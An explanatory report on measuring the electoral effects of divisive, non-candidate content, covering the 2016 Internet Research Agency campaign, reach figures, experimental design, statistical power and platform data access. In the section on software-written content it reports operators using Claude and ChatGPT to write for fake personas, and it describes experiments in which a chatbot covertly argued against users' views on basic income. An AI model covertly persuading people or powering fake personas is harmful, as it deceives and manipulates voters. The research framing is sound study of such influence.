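# Measuring the political influence of AI-generated content about divisive issues

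## What indirect political influence is, and what happened in 2016

Indirect political influence is an effect on votes or turnout from content that names no candidate or party. A post about crime, immigration or gun ownership may leave a reader more worried about the issue, and that worry may later affect which candidate she supports or whether she votes. Interest in the subject grew after the 2016 US presidential election, when investigators found that a Russian organisation had posed as Americans online and had written mostly about divisive issues and much less about the candidates. Interest grew again once language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could write such content in almost any quantity.

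The Russian organisation was the Internet Research Agency (IRA) of St Petersburg. Its most-viewed Facebook ad ran on 19 October 2016, twenty days before the election. The Daily Beast reported that the ad promoted a page called "Back the Badge" and showed an officer's shield over the flashing lights of a police car, with the words "Community of people who support our brave police officers". According to VICE News, the ad appeared on users' screens more than 1.3 million times, drew 73,000 clicks and cost about $1,751, paid in rubles. The IRA targeted it at people whose listed interests included law enforcement, sheriffs and a memorial page for dead officers.

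That text mentions neither Hillary Clinton nor Donald Trump. To find out whether the ad changed a vote, a researcher would have to know who saw it, how those people voted, and how they would have voted if it had never run. Facebook had records of who saw it. State voter files show whether a person voted, but not for whom. No record can show how people would have voted without the ad, so most of the methods in this field are ways of estimating that.

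### The operation

*Exposing Russia's Effort to Sow Discord Online*, by the House Intelligence Committee Democrats, recounts that Special Counsel Robert Mueller indicted 13 Russians and three Russian organisations in February 2018 over interference in US politics. The Democrats also put the ads of the Internet Research Agency (IRA) into a public archive. The Senate Intelligence Committee gave data from Facebook, Twitter and Google to two outside teams, which both published reports in December 2018. DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues wrote *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, and Howard, Ganesh and colleagues wrote *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*. The committee published its own long account in 2019, in the second volume of *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*.

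The Internet Research Agency (IRA) began work in mid-2013 under Yevgeniy Prigozhin, a businessman with close ties to the Kremlin. It trained over a thousand people, who wrote first for Russian and Ukrainian readers and then for Americans. By April 2014 it had a department devoted to the US, and in June two employees toured American states to gather material. Prosecutors said that employees worked day and night shifts matched to US time zones and had lists of American holidays, so that their fake American accounts would post at plausible times and on plausible topics. Managers tracked likes, comments and reposts.

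Staff started on Twitter in 2013 with English-language accounts aimed at Americans, and by January 2015 they were also using Instagram and Facebook. The Senate committee reports that Instagram activity more than tripled after the 2016 election. The companies closed the known accounts during 2017.

On Facebook the IRA ran 81 pages under false identities. DiResta and colleagues sorted them by audience: 30 pages aimed at Black Americans had 1.19 million followers, 25 aimed at the political right had 1.45 million, and 7 aimed at the left had 0.69 million. The rest had almost no followers. The same staff wrote for opposing sides. In May 2016 an IRA page called "Heart of Texas" advertised a protest against Islam outside a Houston Islamic centre, while another, "United Muslims of America", advertised a rally in its defence at the same place and time. The IRA spent $200 on the two events, and real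 people came to both and traded insults.

The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the IRA sought, at the Kremlin's direction, to harm Clinton's chances and support Trump. It also found that most of the effort went into divisive issues such as race, immigration and gun rights, with the aim of turning Americans against each other and their government. One former employee said, "Our task was to set Americans against their own government." The two aims call for different measurements. A campaign to elect Trump should have a measurable effect on votes, but a campaign to spread discord could succeed without changing vote totals, especially if it inflamed both sides equally. Some content was more direct. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an ad that told Black users not to vote.

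### How much of the content named a candidate

On 6 September 2017, Facebook made its first disclosure: it had found roughly 3,000 ads, bought for about $100,000 between June 2015 and May 2017 through some 470 false accounts and pages. infoDOCKET's *Statement by Facebook's Head of Security on Russian Election Interference* (2017) preserves the company's statement that the "vast majority" of the ads did not specifically mention the presidential election, voting or a particular candidate. Fortune's *Facebook Says Russia-Based Operation Likely Spent Big on Divisive Ads* (2017) lists immigration, race and gay rights among the ads' subjects.

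Later counts bear the company out. The row on ads below comes from the Senate committee and the other rows from DiResta and colleagues.

| Content | Items counted | Share naming Clinton or Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Ads that users saw before the election | 1,519 | 5% |
| Facebook posts | 61,483 | 7% |
| Instagram posts | 116,205 | 18% |
| Tweets, in all languages | 10,401,029 | 6% |

The percentages for posts are approximate. Each adds the share naming Trump to the share naming Clinton, so a post that named both is counted twice and the true figure is somewhat lower. But the Twitter figure understates the share for American readers, because over half the IRA's tweets were in Russian and only 36% were in English. If nearly all the mentions of the candidates were in the English tweets, the share among those would be closer to 17%.

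A post can also concern an election without naming either candidate. DiResta and colleagues counted about 686,000 election-related posts against 6.5 million others, which makes a little under 10% of the total. Those posts drew a quarter of all engagement, meaning likes, shares, comments and the like. (The team printed 11% and 33%, but those numbers divide the election material by the non-election material and not by the whole.)

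Race was the largest subject. Over 66% of the Facebook ads contained a race-related term, by the Senate committee's count, and 1,063 of the 1,107 YouTube videos dealt with Black Lives Matter and police brutality. Counting terms is a crude measure because it groups angry posts about police shootings with posts praising Black-owned businesses, and the IRA published many of both. Among the most shared and liked Facebook posts, Howard and colleagues found support for gun ownership, attacks on immigrants and refugees, and anger at police violence, along with some material against Obama and for Trump.

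Published totals differ between sources, mostly because the companies gave different data to different recipients. Facebook gave a figure of "roughly 3,000" ads, but the data for the Senate contained 3,393 and the House release contained 3,517. Howard and colleagues count 67,502 Facebook posts, while DiResta and colleagues count 61,483 "unique" ones. The difference is probably due to duplicates, which DiResta and colleagues complained of in the companies' files. The Senate committee calls all 10.4 million tweets original creations, but about 4 million of them were retweets. Comparisons between platforms are even less reliable, because Twitter supplied tweets in many languages, while Facebook supplied only English-language activity and left out personal profiles and groups.

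The Senate committee had a more basic objection to counting posts. IRA staff spent most of their time making their characters credible, and then slipped in a message that mattered. The "Army of Jesus" page, with over 216,000 followers, published devotional lines day after day in the autumn of 2016. On 1 November it announced that Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it returned to devotional posts. That page was almost entirely non-political by a count of posts. The same problem applies to the "Back the Badge" ad, which invited people to follow a page. Whatever effect it had may have come from what followers read there later. The low percentages therefore describe the content accurately but are poor evidence of what the IRA wanted.

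### What the reach figures count

Facebook estimated that approximately 126 million people "may have been served" at least one IRA post over two years, which is the figure most people remember. It first counted 29 million people who had received the posts in their News Feeds, then estimated how many more might have received them after some of those people shared them. The figure measures potential exposure, meaning that the posts could have appeared in front of these people. It counts someone who scrolled past one post in 2015 the same as someone who read "Blacktivist" every morning. Facebook added that the posts made up about 1 in 23,000 items in News Feed.

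The other figures measure other things:

- 11.4 million people in the US saw at least one ad, by Facebook's estimate, but 56% of all ad views came after the election.
- 20 million people received IRA content on Instagram. DiResta and colleagues think the number too low, since Instagram had no built-in way to share a post and copies are hard to trace.
- 1.4 million Twitter users engaged with the tweets, for example by liking or replying.
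- 288 million is Twitter's count of views, not people, between 1 September and 15 November 2016.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that Facebook's 126 million and Twitter's 288 million cannot be compared, because the first counts people over two years and the second counts views over ten weeks. Their own estimate for Twitter is that at least 32 million US users were potentially exposed in the eight months before the vote. Howard and colleagues mistakenly write in their summary that "over 30 million users" shared IRA posts. The data behind it record just under 31 million shares, and a single user could account for hundreds of them.

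None of these numbers measures persuasion. A person who shares a post supporting the police probably supported them already. DiResta and colleagues wrote that their data did not allow a strong judgement about the effect on the election. The companies had left out users' comments and any record of how people came to follow the accounts, both of which the team considered key to gauging impact.

### People wrote it, and software now can

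People did most of this writing. DiResta and colleagues found that automated accounts mainly tweeted headlines and repeated other accounts' posts, while people ran the characters who argued, joked and made friends. We can therefore apply the evidence from 2016 to AI-written content only by analogy.

Writing by hand was slow. In the summer of 2016 the American department had more than 80 employees and produced more than 1,000 items a week, or about a dozen per person. Applicants for the Facebook team had to pass an English test, and those who got in earned double. Even so, one of the most successful Twitter personas copied a television station's headline word for word, and this habit of copying probably hid weak English.

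A language model removes most of these limits. It can write a thousand short posts in fluent American English for a few dollars. It can also word each one differently, which makes a network harder to detect by searching for repeated text. And it can hold a separate conversation with every person who replies. IRA staff did this too, but each of them could handle only a limited number of conversations in a shift.

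Operators have already tried this. *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a business that sold political influence to clients. It ran more than 100 false personas and used Claude to write for them and to decide whether each should like, share, answer or ignore a given post. The accounts dealt with tens of thousands of real users, but no post went viral. In June 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* that it had banned accounts, apparently of Chinese origin, that generated posts on both sides of divisive American questions. The Houston operation used the same method, but with an office full of writers. Both companies could see what their models produced, but neither measured whether it changed readers' minds.

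The IRA's results give a reason to doubt that cheaper text means more influence. Twenty of its 81 Facebook pages collected 99% of the engagement. The agency was short of readers, not text, and a model that writes more text does not fix that. Conversation may be different, since a chatbot that persuades people one at a time does not need followers.

### Causes and comparisons

"Back the Badge" caused a vote if someone who saw the ad voted differently from how she would have voted without it. Researchers can't observe how that same person would have voted without the ad, so they use a comparison group of similar people who did not see it.

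It is hard to find a comparison group that resembles the people who saw the ad. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of the people who saw it voted for Trump, compared with 46% of everyone else. That gap would not measure the ad's effect, because the IRA aimed the ad at people already interested in sheriffs and fallen officers, many of whom would have voted for Trump anyway. This is confounding, a difference between exposed and unexposed people that itself affects the outcome. It was severe in 2016. Eady and colleagues found that strong Republicans on Twitter were potentially exposed to about nine times as many IRA posts as Democrats or independents. Anyone who compared heavily exposed users with the rest would have found more Trump voters in the heavily exposed group even if the posts had no effect.

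One remedy is to make the groups alike after the fact. Kim and colleagues weighted some unexposed people more heavily than others until the exposed and unexposed groups matched on 35 traits. This method corrects only for the listed traits. If the groups also differ in something that nobody recorded, such as anger over a recent local shooting, the comparison is still biased, and there is no sure way to tell from the data whether they do.

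Random assignment avoids that problem. The researcher decides by chance, as if tossing a coin, who sees the content and who doesn't. Because the toss has no connection with party, temperament or anything else about a person, the two groups will be alike on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow, and statisticians can calculate how large they are likely to be. Nobody randomly withheld the IRA's posts from Americans in 2016, so every estimate of how those posts affected real votes relies on groups that were not randomly assigned.

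Researchers report the differences they find in two units. For votes and turnout they use the percentage point, which is the difference between two percentages. If turnout falls from 65% to 64%, it has fallen by one point, although the number of voters has fallen by about 1.5%. For opinions they use the standard deviation (SD), because one survey may ask about immigration on a scale of 1 to 7 and another on a scale of 0 to 100. The SD measures how spread out people's answers are; on many scales about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If the SD on a 100-point scale is 25, a message that moves the average by 2.5 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. That would move a person from the middle of the population to a place ahead of about 54% of it. An effect in SDs doesn't show how many votes change, since many people can change their opinion of the police a little and still vote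 as they always have.

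## Defining the effect and working out how large a study it needs

Suppose a woman in a closely divided state spends the autumn reading posts about attacks on police officers. None of them names a candidate, but they could still change what she does in November in at least five ways.

She may change her opinion, for instance by coming to favour longer prison sentences, and then prefer the candidate who promises them. She may keep her opinion but give the issue more weight, which political scientists call priming. For example, she may always have favoured longer sentences but used to vote on health care, and now she votes on crime. She may think worse of the party that governs the cities where the attacks happened. She may come to dislike people on the other side of the argument and vote to keep their party out. Or she may change whether she votes, because she is angry enough to stand in a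 long queue or because the subject has put her off politics.

A survey question about prison sentences would measure only the change of opinion, and the other changes may not follow it. In two survey experiments, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had the language model GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. Most versions of the messages moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the position GPT-4 argued for, and willingness to vote for a candidate with that position rose by a similar amount. Respect for people who disagreed mostly did not change, even though participants' opinions had moved closer to theirs. The voting result probably overstates the messages' effect, because the question described a candidate by a single position, while a real ballot gives a name and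 usually a party.

The routes can also work against each other. If the posts make the woman prefer a tough-on-crime candidate but also leave her too disgusted to vote, the candidate loses a vote. Researchers who ask for her opinion will still see a gain for that candidate. An estimate of the effect on votes includes every route, so researchers don't need to know which ones operated.

### The effect on one person and on a group

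Let Y stand for the outcome, say 1 if the woman votes and 0 if she does not. Y(1) is what she does if she sees the content, and Y(0) is what she does if she doesn't. The effect on her is the difference:

individual effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

The effect on a person's turnout equals −1 if the content keeps her at home, +1 if it brings her out to vote, and 0 if she would have done the same either way. The outcome can also be an opinion. In an example from *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011), the effect is a person's view on immigration after a negative news story about immigrants, minus the view the same person would have held after an unrelated story. Researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes for each person, so they estimate the average effect over many people.

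Opposite effects on different people can cancel out in an average. If posts bring one person in a hundred to the polls and keep another at home, the average effect on turnout is zero, although two people in a hundred behaved differently. This matters for an operation like the IRA's, which wrote for both sides, and for the election result, which depends on whose supporters stayed at home.

Outside a questionnaire, researchers can assign content to people but cannot make them look at it. They therefore work with two averages. The assignment effect is the average difference between people assigned to receive the content and people not assigned, whether or not they saw it. The effect among the exposed is the average effect on people who saw the content because they were assigned to it. A simple division connects them:

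effect among the exposed = assignment effect ÷ difference in exposure

In an invented example, researchers arrange for posts about policing to enter the feeds of one random group and not another. 40% of the assigned group see the posts, as do 10% of the other group, because friends share them. Turnout is 0.15 percentage points lower in the assigned group. Assignment changed exposure for 30% of people, so the whole drop must have come from them, and turnout among them fell by 0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.5 percentage points.

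Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, made this calculation with real data. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in ordinary life. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever there was an opening in the conversation. The assignment effect was 0.034 SD. Assignment raised the share of people who met the argument at least once by 51 percentage points, and dividing by 0.51 gives about 0.067 SD (the published figure, from unrounded numbers, is 0.068). The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, grew in the same proportion, from 0.018 to 0.035, so dividing gives a larger estimate but no stronger evidence that there is an effect.

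Comparing the people who encountered the argument with everyone in the control group would reintroduce confounding, although it would be simpler. The chatbot raised the argument in conversations about jobs and money, and people who have many such conversations may differ politically from other people.

### What the division takes for granted

Justifying the division requires assumptions beyond random assignment. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) sets them out, and most are more plausible for door-to-door canvassing than for a social media feed.

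One assumption is that a person's outcome does not depend on which group other people were assigned to. This assumption fails when a participant repeats the chatbot's argument to a friend in the control group and it affects the friend's outcome, which is called a spillover effect.

Another assumption, the exclusion restriction, is that assignment changes the outcome only through exposure as the researchers define it. In the chatbot experiment, exposure meant at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. If the hidden instruction also slanted some answers about taxes or welfare that didn't mention basic income, people who received only those answers would count as unexposed. Any change in their opinions would still be included in the division as if it had occurred in the exposed group, making the effect on that group look too large.

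Researchers also have to assume that assigning people to see the content makes none of them less likely to see it, which statisticians call monotonicity. Someone who notices a run of police posts, gets annoyed and mutes every account that mentions crime may end up seeing fewer police posts than if the researchers had not assigned her to see them. Broockman and colleagues can make the stronger assumption that nobody in the control group receives the treatment at all, which is reasonable when a canvasser works from a list of addresses but would rarely be true of posts that people share.

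Even when its assumptions hold, the effect among the exposed describes only people whose exposure depended on the assignment, so it leaves out enthusiasts who would have found the content anyway. A yes-or-no definition of exposure also treats someone who encountered the argument once the same as someone who encountered it ten times. The assignment effect has fewer of these problems and is more useful for predicting what would happen if a company gave its chatbot the same instruction. The effect among the exposed is more useful for studying how the content affects the people it reaches.

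### Compared with what?

Y(0) has no definite value until researchers specify what the person sees instead. If an IRA post about a police shooting had not appeared in a man's feed, something else would have, such as a cousin's holiday photographs or a clip about the same shooting from an American news channel. The post may have had a noticeable effect compared with the photographs but almost none compared with the clip, because the clip would have made him just as angry.

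Both answers are correct because the two comparisons measure different things. Comparing a message with non-political content measures the effect of political content on this subject. Comparing it with other political content is stricter, since it isolates what this message adds to the arguments people already hear. A comparison with no content also includes the effect of spending several minutes reading or chatting. To estimate how a real operation affected an election, the right comparison is with whatever people would have seen without the operation, presumably a mixture that nobody recorded.

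Most experimenters give the control group a placebo, a similar activity on an unrelated subject. At the end of the eight weeks, Velez and colleagues had some participants chat with a chatbot that openly argued about basic income, while the others chatted about their impressions of autumn. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the control group discussed fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners with a language model. A placebo chat keeps the time spent and the novelty of talking to a machine the same for both groups. It isn't necessarily neutral, though, because recycling and fluoride are both matters of public policy, and discussing either could remind people of their views on government.

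Porter and Velez (2022), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, reviewed published experiments and found that researchers used placebos inconsistently. They recommend averaging over many placebo texts, so that the result does not depend on the oddities of any single text. Control groups can differ in form as well as subject. Argyle and colleagues combined people who read a static text and people who had an interactive chat in their control group, so their estimates for persuasive conversations may include a little of the effect of chatting itself.

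Automated content can also be compared with people doing the same job. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model and professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give away part of a £1 bonus. The model raised giving by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, 14.7 points more than the canvassers did. For a campaign, the relevant figure is 14.7 points if it would otherwise have hired canvassers and 21.3 if it would otherwise have done nothing.

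### Why multiplying the steps is unsafe

Asking people their opinions is easier than observing their votes, so an obvious shortcut is to multiply one study's estimate of how much the content changes an attitude by another study's estimate of how much that attitude changes votes. The result seems to give the effect of the content on votes.

Suppose posts about crime raise the share of people worried about it by 10 points, and worried people are 30 points more likely to vote Republican. Multiplying these figures gives a 3-point gain for the Republicans. But the 30-point gap is confounded, because many of the worried people were Republicans before they were worried.

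Running an experiment on the posts does not repair this. The researchers randomised the posts and left the worry to develop by itself, in some people and not in others. Imai and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in an experiment on immigration news, in which threatening stories made people anxious and anxious people opposed immigration more. A fearful disposition or a conservative outlook could produce both the anxiety and the opposition. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* complains that statisticians have criticised this kind of analysis for decades and that psychologists have largely carried on with it. (A mediator is the thing in the middle, here the worry.)

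A more careful researcher might randomise both steps, with one experiment on whether posts cause worry and a separate one on whether worry changes voting. Multiplying the two estimated effects can still give the wrong answer, and even the wrong sign. Imai and colleagues prove this with a small numerical example. The table below adapts it to worry about crime and turnout among 100 invented people. Those listed under "stay at home" vote only if they are not worried, and those listed under "vote" vote only if they are worried.

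| People | Worried without the posts | Worried after the posts | Worry makes them | Change in votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | Yes | Stay at home | −30 |
| 30 | No | No | Vote | 0 |
| 10 | Yes | No | Stay at home | +10 |
| 30 | Yes | Yes | Vote | 0 |

The posts raise the number of worried people from 40 to 60 out of 100, an effect of +0.2. If an experimenter made all 100 people worried, 60 would vote, and if she kept them all from worrying, 40 would, so the average effect of worry on voting is also +0.2. Multiplying the two effects gives +0.04, or four extra votes, but the posts actually reduce the number of votes by 20. This happens because the people they worry are exactly those whom worry keeps from voting, and the posts do not affect the people whom worry would lead to vote.

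That population is contrived, but a researcher could not tell from the two experiments if it were the true one. *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects* (Glynn, 2012) shows that multiplying average effects can reverse the sign of the answer or produce a false zero, even when the researcher has estimated each step without bias.

There is some evidence that the people who change at one step differ from those who change at the next. Hackenburg and colleagues had language models try to persuade 14,779 British adults to support a real petition and to sign it. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, and also raised support for the petitions. However, the versions that raised support most were not the ones that raised signing most. Telling models to argue with facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 SD, against 0.07 for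 other instructions, but the effects on signing were nearly the same (12 and 13 points). Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who already had.

The last finding is the strongest evidence against the shortcut, though it comes from an exploratory analysis. The paper emphasises the lack of correlation between the two kinds of effect, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. One of the studies compared eight strategies, and with eight data points a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. In the experiment with canvassers, the models' advantage in changing attitudes did carry over to donations, but the researchers had chosen the persuasion strategy with donations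 in mind. Language models can evidently change both attitudes and actions, but there is no known way to calculate the size of one effect from the size of the other.

The safest course is to randomise the content and measure voting itself. This gives the total effect but doesn't show how the content produced it. Researchers who also want to study the mechanism can vary the content, for example by showing some people a report of a crime with a frightening photograph and others the same report without it. The difference between the groups measures the effect of the photograph, though that effect may not be due to fear alone. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) warns that some obstacles to studying mediators remain even in experiments.

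### From an effect to a number of votes

Once researchers have estimated an effect on turnout, they can convert it into a number of voters with simple arithmetic. In a state with 4 million eligible adults, if 15% saw a body of content and turnout among them fell by half a percentage point, 3,000 fewer people would vote.

- Exposed people: 4,000,000 × 0.15 = 600,000
- Votes lost: 600,000 × 0.005 = 3,000
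- If those people would have split 80–20, one candidate loses 2,400 votes and the other loses 600, so the margin moves by 1,800

George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, which gave him the presidency. In most elections the margin is so much larger that 1,800 votes would not change the result.

How the 3,000 people would have split their votes matters as much as the turnout effect. If they would have divided evenly, the margin would not move. Each voter who switches candidates moves the margin by two votes, while each who abstains moves it by one, because switching takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. With turnout of 65%, about 390,000 of the exposed people vote. If the content made 0.5% of them switch in the same direction, those 1,950 people would move the margin by 3,900 votes.

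To estimate a total effect, researchers can multiply the effect among the exposed by the number of people exposed, or the assignment effect by the number assigned. Multiplying an assignment effect by the share exposed is a mistake because it discounts for non-exposure twice. The opposite mistake is to multiply the effect on people who saw the content by the number who might have seen it. A calculation that starts from Facebook's estimate that 126 million people might have seen the IRA's posts makes this mistake, and its result will be too high by an unknown amount.

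A single figure also looks more precise than it is. Suppose the estimate of half a point came with a 95% interval from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 0.3. The same arithmetic then gives a range from 7,800 votes lost to 1,800 gained, before counting any spillover.

### How many people a study needs

A small effect is easily lost among chance differences unless the groups are large. A standard formula gives the size they need:

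n per group = 15.7 × variance ÷ effect²

The variance is the square of the SD, so it equals 1 when the effect is measured in SDs. For a yes-or-no outcome such as turnout, it is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of people who vote. The formula gives 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. It assumes the usual 5% two-sided test, under which researchers report an effect only if chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

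The number 15.7 comes from those two choices. To pass the test, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass it 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.80 in all. The standard error of a difference between two groups of n people is the square root of (2 × variance ÷ n). Setting the effect equal to 2.80 times that and solving for n gives 2 × 2.80² × variance ÷ effect², and 2 × 2.80² is about 15.7. A one-sided test, in which the researcher commits in advance to one direction, lowers the number to 12.4.

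| Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | 121 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 |
| 5 points, on a question that splits people 50–50 | 1,570 |
| 1 point, on the same question | 39,300 |
| 0.5 points of turnout, from a base of 65% | 143,000 |

Because the formula squares the effect, an effect half as large needs four times as many people. A small survey experiment could detect the 0.36 SD effect in the top row, which Velez and colleagues found for one conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. The simplest study design would need about 35,000 people across its two groups to detect the roughly 0.03 SD effect that the same subject produced in ordinary use.

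All these figures assume that everyone assigned to the content sees it. Otherwise, the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the exposure rate, so if only one person in five sees the content, the sample must be 25 times as large. Broockman and colleagues give the example of canvassers who change the minds of 5% of the people they speak to but find only 20% of people at home. The effect over the whole assigned group is 1 percentage point, and the study needs about 80,000 survey responses instead of the 3,200 that would have been enough if everyone had answered the door. At $3 a knock and $5 a survey, the cost rises from $20,800 to $520,000.

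A placebo design avoids part of that loss. Canvassers also visit the control group, but talk to them about something unrelated, such as recycling. The researchers then know who in each group opens the door and can compare only those people. In the example, they would need to knock on about 16,000 doors and survey the 3,200 people who answered. The method fails if the placebo changes the outcome, if it reaches a different kind of person than the treatment does, or if different people drop out of the two groups. Online, reaching the same kind of person is the difficult part, because a platform's software may well deliver an ad about policing and an ad about recycling to different users.

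### What a baseline survey saves

Most of the variation in people's opinions exists before a study begins. Researchers can adjust for much of it by asking the same questions beforehand. This reduces the required sample size to (1 − ρ²) times what it would otherwise be, where ρ is the correlation between people's answers before and after.

The reduction in sample size depends heavily on the quality of the questions. With one question, Broockman and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between the two surveys, so ρ² is 0.25 and the sample falls by a quarter. When they averaged several questions on the same subject into an index, the correlation rose to 0.9 and ρ² to 0.81. For the target of 0.03 SD, the required sample falls from 17,400 people per group to about 13,100 with a single question and about 3,300 with an index. Commercial and administrative data on voters are a poor substitute.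 In one study that Broockman and colleagues cite, such data predicted 0.5% of the variance in presidential vote choice, which would reduce a sample by only one person in 200.

Velez and colleagues used this method, measuring opinions on basic income six times before the chatbot began to argue and asking three questions about it at the end. With 2,566 people in the final survey, their standard error was 0.018 SD, roughly half what it would have been without the earlier measurements. This gave them 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.05 SD. Their estimate of 0.034 SD was smaller than that, and its 95% interval just reached zero.

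Turnout benefits less because a person either votes in a given election or doesn't, so researchers can't average ten measurements of it. Past voting does predict future voting. If age and voting history explained 30% of the variance (an invented figure), the study would need 100,000 people per group instead of 143,000. States also publish who voted, so researchers can study turnout without paying for surveys, which they would need to study which candidate people chose.

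### Effects that matter and that studies miss

The half-point fall in turnout moved the imaginary state's margin by 1,800 votes. An experiment with 2,000 people in each group, large by the standards of survey research, would have about a 6% chance of detecting that fall, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm if the content had no effect. Any significant result would also exaggerate the effect. The 95% interval would extend about 3 points either side of the estimate, or nearly 18,000 votes in each direction among the 600,000 exposed people. A finding of "no significant effect" would therefore not show whether the content changed the outcome of the close election.

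In the chatbot experiment, Velez and colleagues treated one of their questions as a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved support by 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. They call the persuasive effect small, but also write that effects of this size could matter in a close election. An effect can be small compared with other kinds of persuasion and still be large enough to matter when compared with a winning margin.

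Studying content that few people see requires an even larger sample. Suppose researchers could have randomised who was assigned to the content in the imaginary state, and 15% of those assigned to it had seen it, while nobody else had. The half-point effect among people who saw it would become 0.075 points across the assigned group. Without a placebo design or earlier measurements, researchers would need about 6.3 million people per group to detect that effect, but the state has only 4 million eligible adults.

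None of this is evidence that such effects exist. A study too small to rule out a loss of 3,000 votes is also too small to establish one, so someone who believes that AI-generated content swung a close election needs a better argument than a study's failure to rule it out.

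## Recording who saw the content and what they did afterwards

The calculations so far require researchers to know who saw the content and what those people did next, and both are hard to find out. Platform companies know what they showed each user but rarely release data on individuals, and few people can reliably remember which posts they scrolled past three weeks ago.

### Ways of recording exposure

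**Platform view counts** are the only records that cover everyone who uses a service, but the company decides what to release and usually releases summaries. Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* describes URL Shares, a data set that gives the demographics of people who viewed or shared links on Facebook between January 2017 and October 2022. It includes only links that users shared publicly more than 100 times, so it omits pictures posted without a link. A researcher could learn that a story about immigration reached mostly older women, but not which women, so she could not match individual views to votes.

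**Reconstructed timelines** start from a list of the accounts a person follows. Researchers collect those accounts' posts and work out which ones could have appeared in the person's feed. Eady and colleagues did this for Twitter in 2016, so their figures measure potential exposure. The method counts posts that appeared while the user was asleep, and it misses posts that the platform recommended from accounts the user did not follow. Researchers also need access to posts from the platform. Kim and colleagues object that people choose which accounts to follow, so this measure of exposure partly reflects their politics.

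**Tracking tools** record what reaches the screen. In the autumn of 2016, Kim and colleagues had about 13,500 Americans install EScope, a program that worked like an ad blocker, except that it copied ads instead of hiding them. For six weeks it sent the researchers each ad with the time, the page it linked to and an anonymous code for the user. The researchers controlled these data and needed nothing from Facebook. But the study covered only paid ads, so it missed the ordinary posts that made up most of the IRA's output. Browser tools also miss what people see in phone apps, and no tracking tool covers people who refuse to install it.

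Advertisers choose who sees their ads, but they can base that choice on users' own behavior. Kim and colleagues' argument that exposure to ads is free of self-selection because advertisers choose the audience therefore seems too strong. For example, the IRA aimed its "Don't go to vote" ad at people whose listed interests included Malcolm X and African American history, and Facebook inferred such interests largely from what people did on the site.

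**Donated data** are files that people download from their own accounts and give to researchers. Participants control access, but the company decides what the files contain. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, calls the current process fragmented and largely retrospective. People who don't want to share their viewing history with researchers can decline, and they may differ politically from those who agree.

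**Chatbot logs** contain both sides of a conversation in full. They matter more than logs of posts because a chatbot writes each reply for one person, and there may be no other copy. Velez and colleagues ran their own chatbot, so they could search its logs for conversations where it had argued about basic income. For commercial chatbots, only the company has the logs, and one service's logs don't show what the same person asked another. Political information increasingly passes through these systems. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), a survey for a political consultants' foundation found that one in five US voters planned to use AI to look into a race, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary.

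### Access to platform data in 2025 and 2026

Much of the research on 2016 relied on data that Twitter supplied cheaply or free. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, as Boutopoulou recounts, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers had used to follow public posts. A team that wanted to reconstruct timelines on X today would have to pay, collect the posts from web pages at some legal risk, or apply for access under European law.

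Meta's replacement is its Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts. Researchers work on the data inside a closed computing environment, and both Meta and TikTok forbid them to export data from such environments (Democracy Reporting International, 2025). That makes it hard to link posts to a survey or voter file held elsewhere. Secure computing also costs money. SOMAR (2026), a social media archive at the University of Michigan, announced that it would charge $371 a month for its own data enclave, plus $1,000 to set up a new user, or $5,452 for the first year.

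Researchers who get access to a platform's data may still not find what users saw. Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* describes a test during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, in which researchers ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok and saved every post the services recommended. They then requested those same posts through the companies' research tools. The tools restricted which posts were available, removed some of the information attached to them and limited how researchers could work with them. Test accounts are useful for checks like this one, but they cannot show whether content changed people's opinions or votes.

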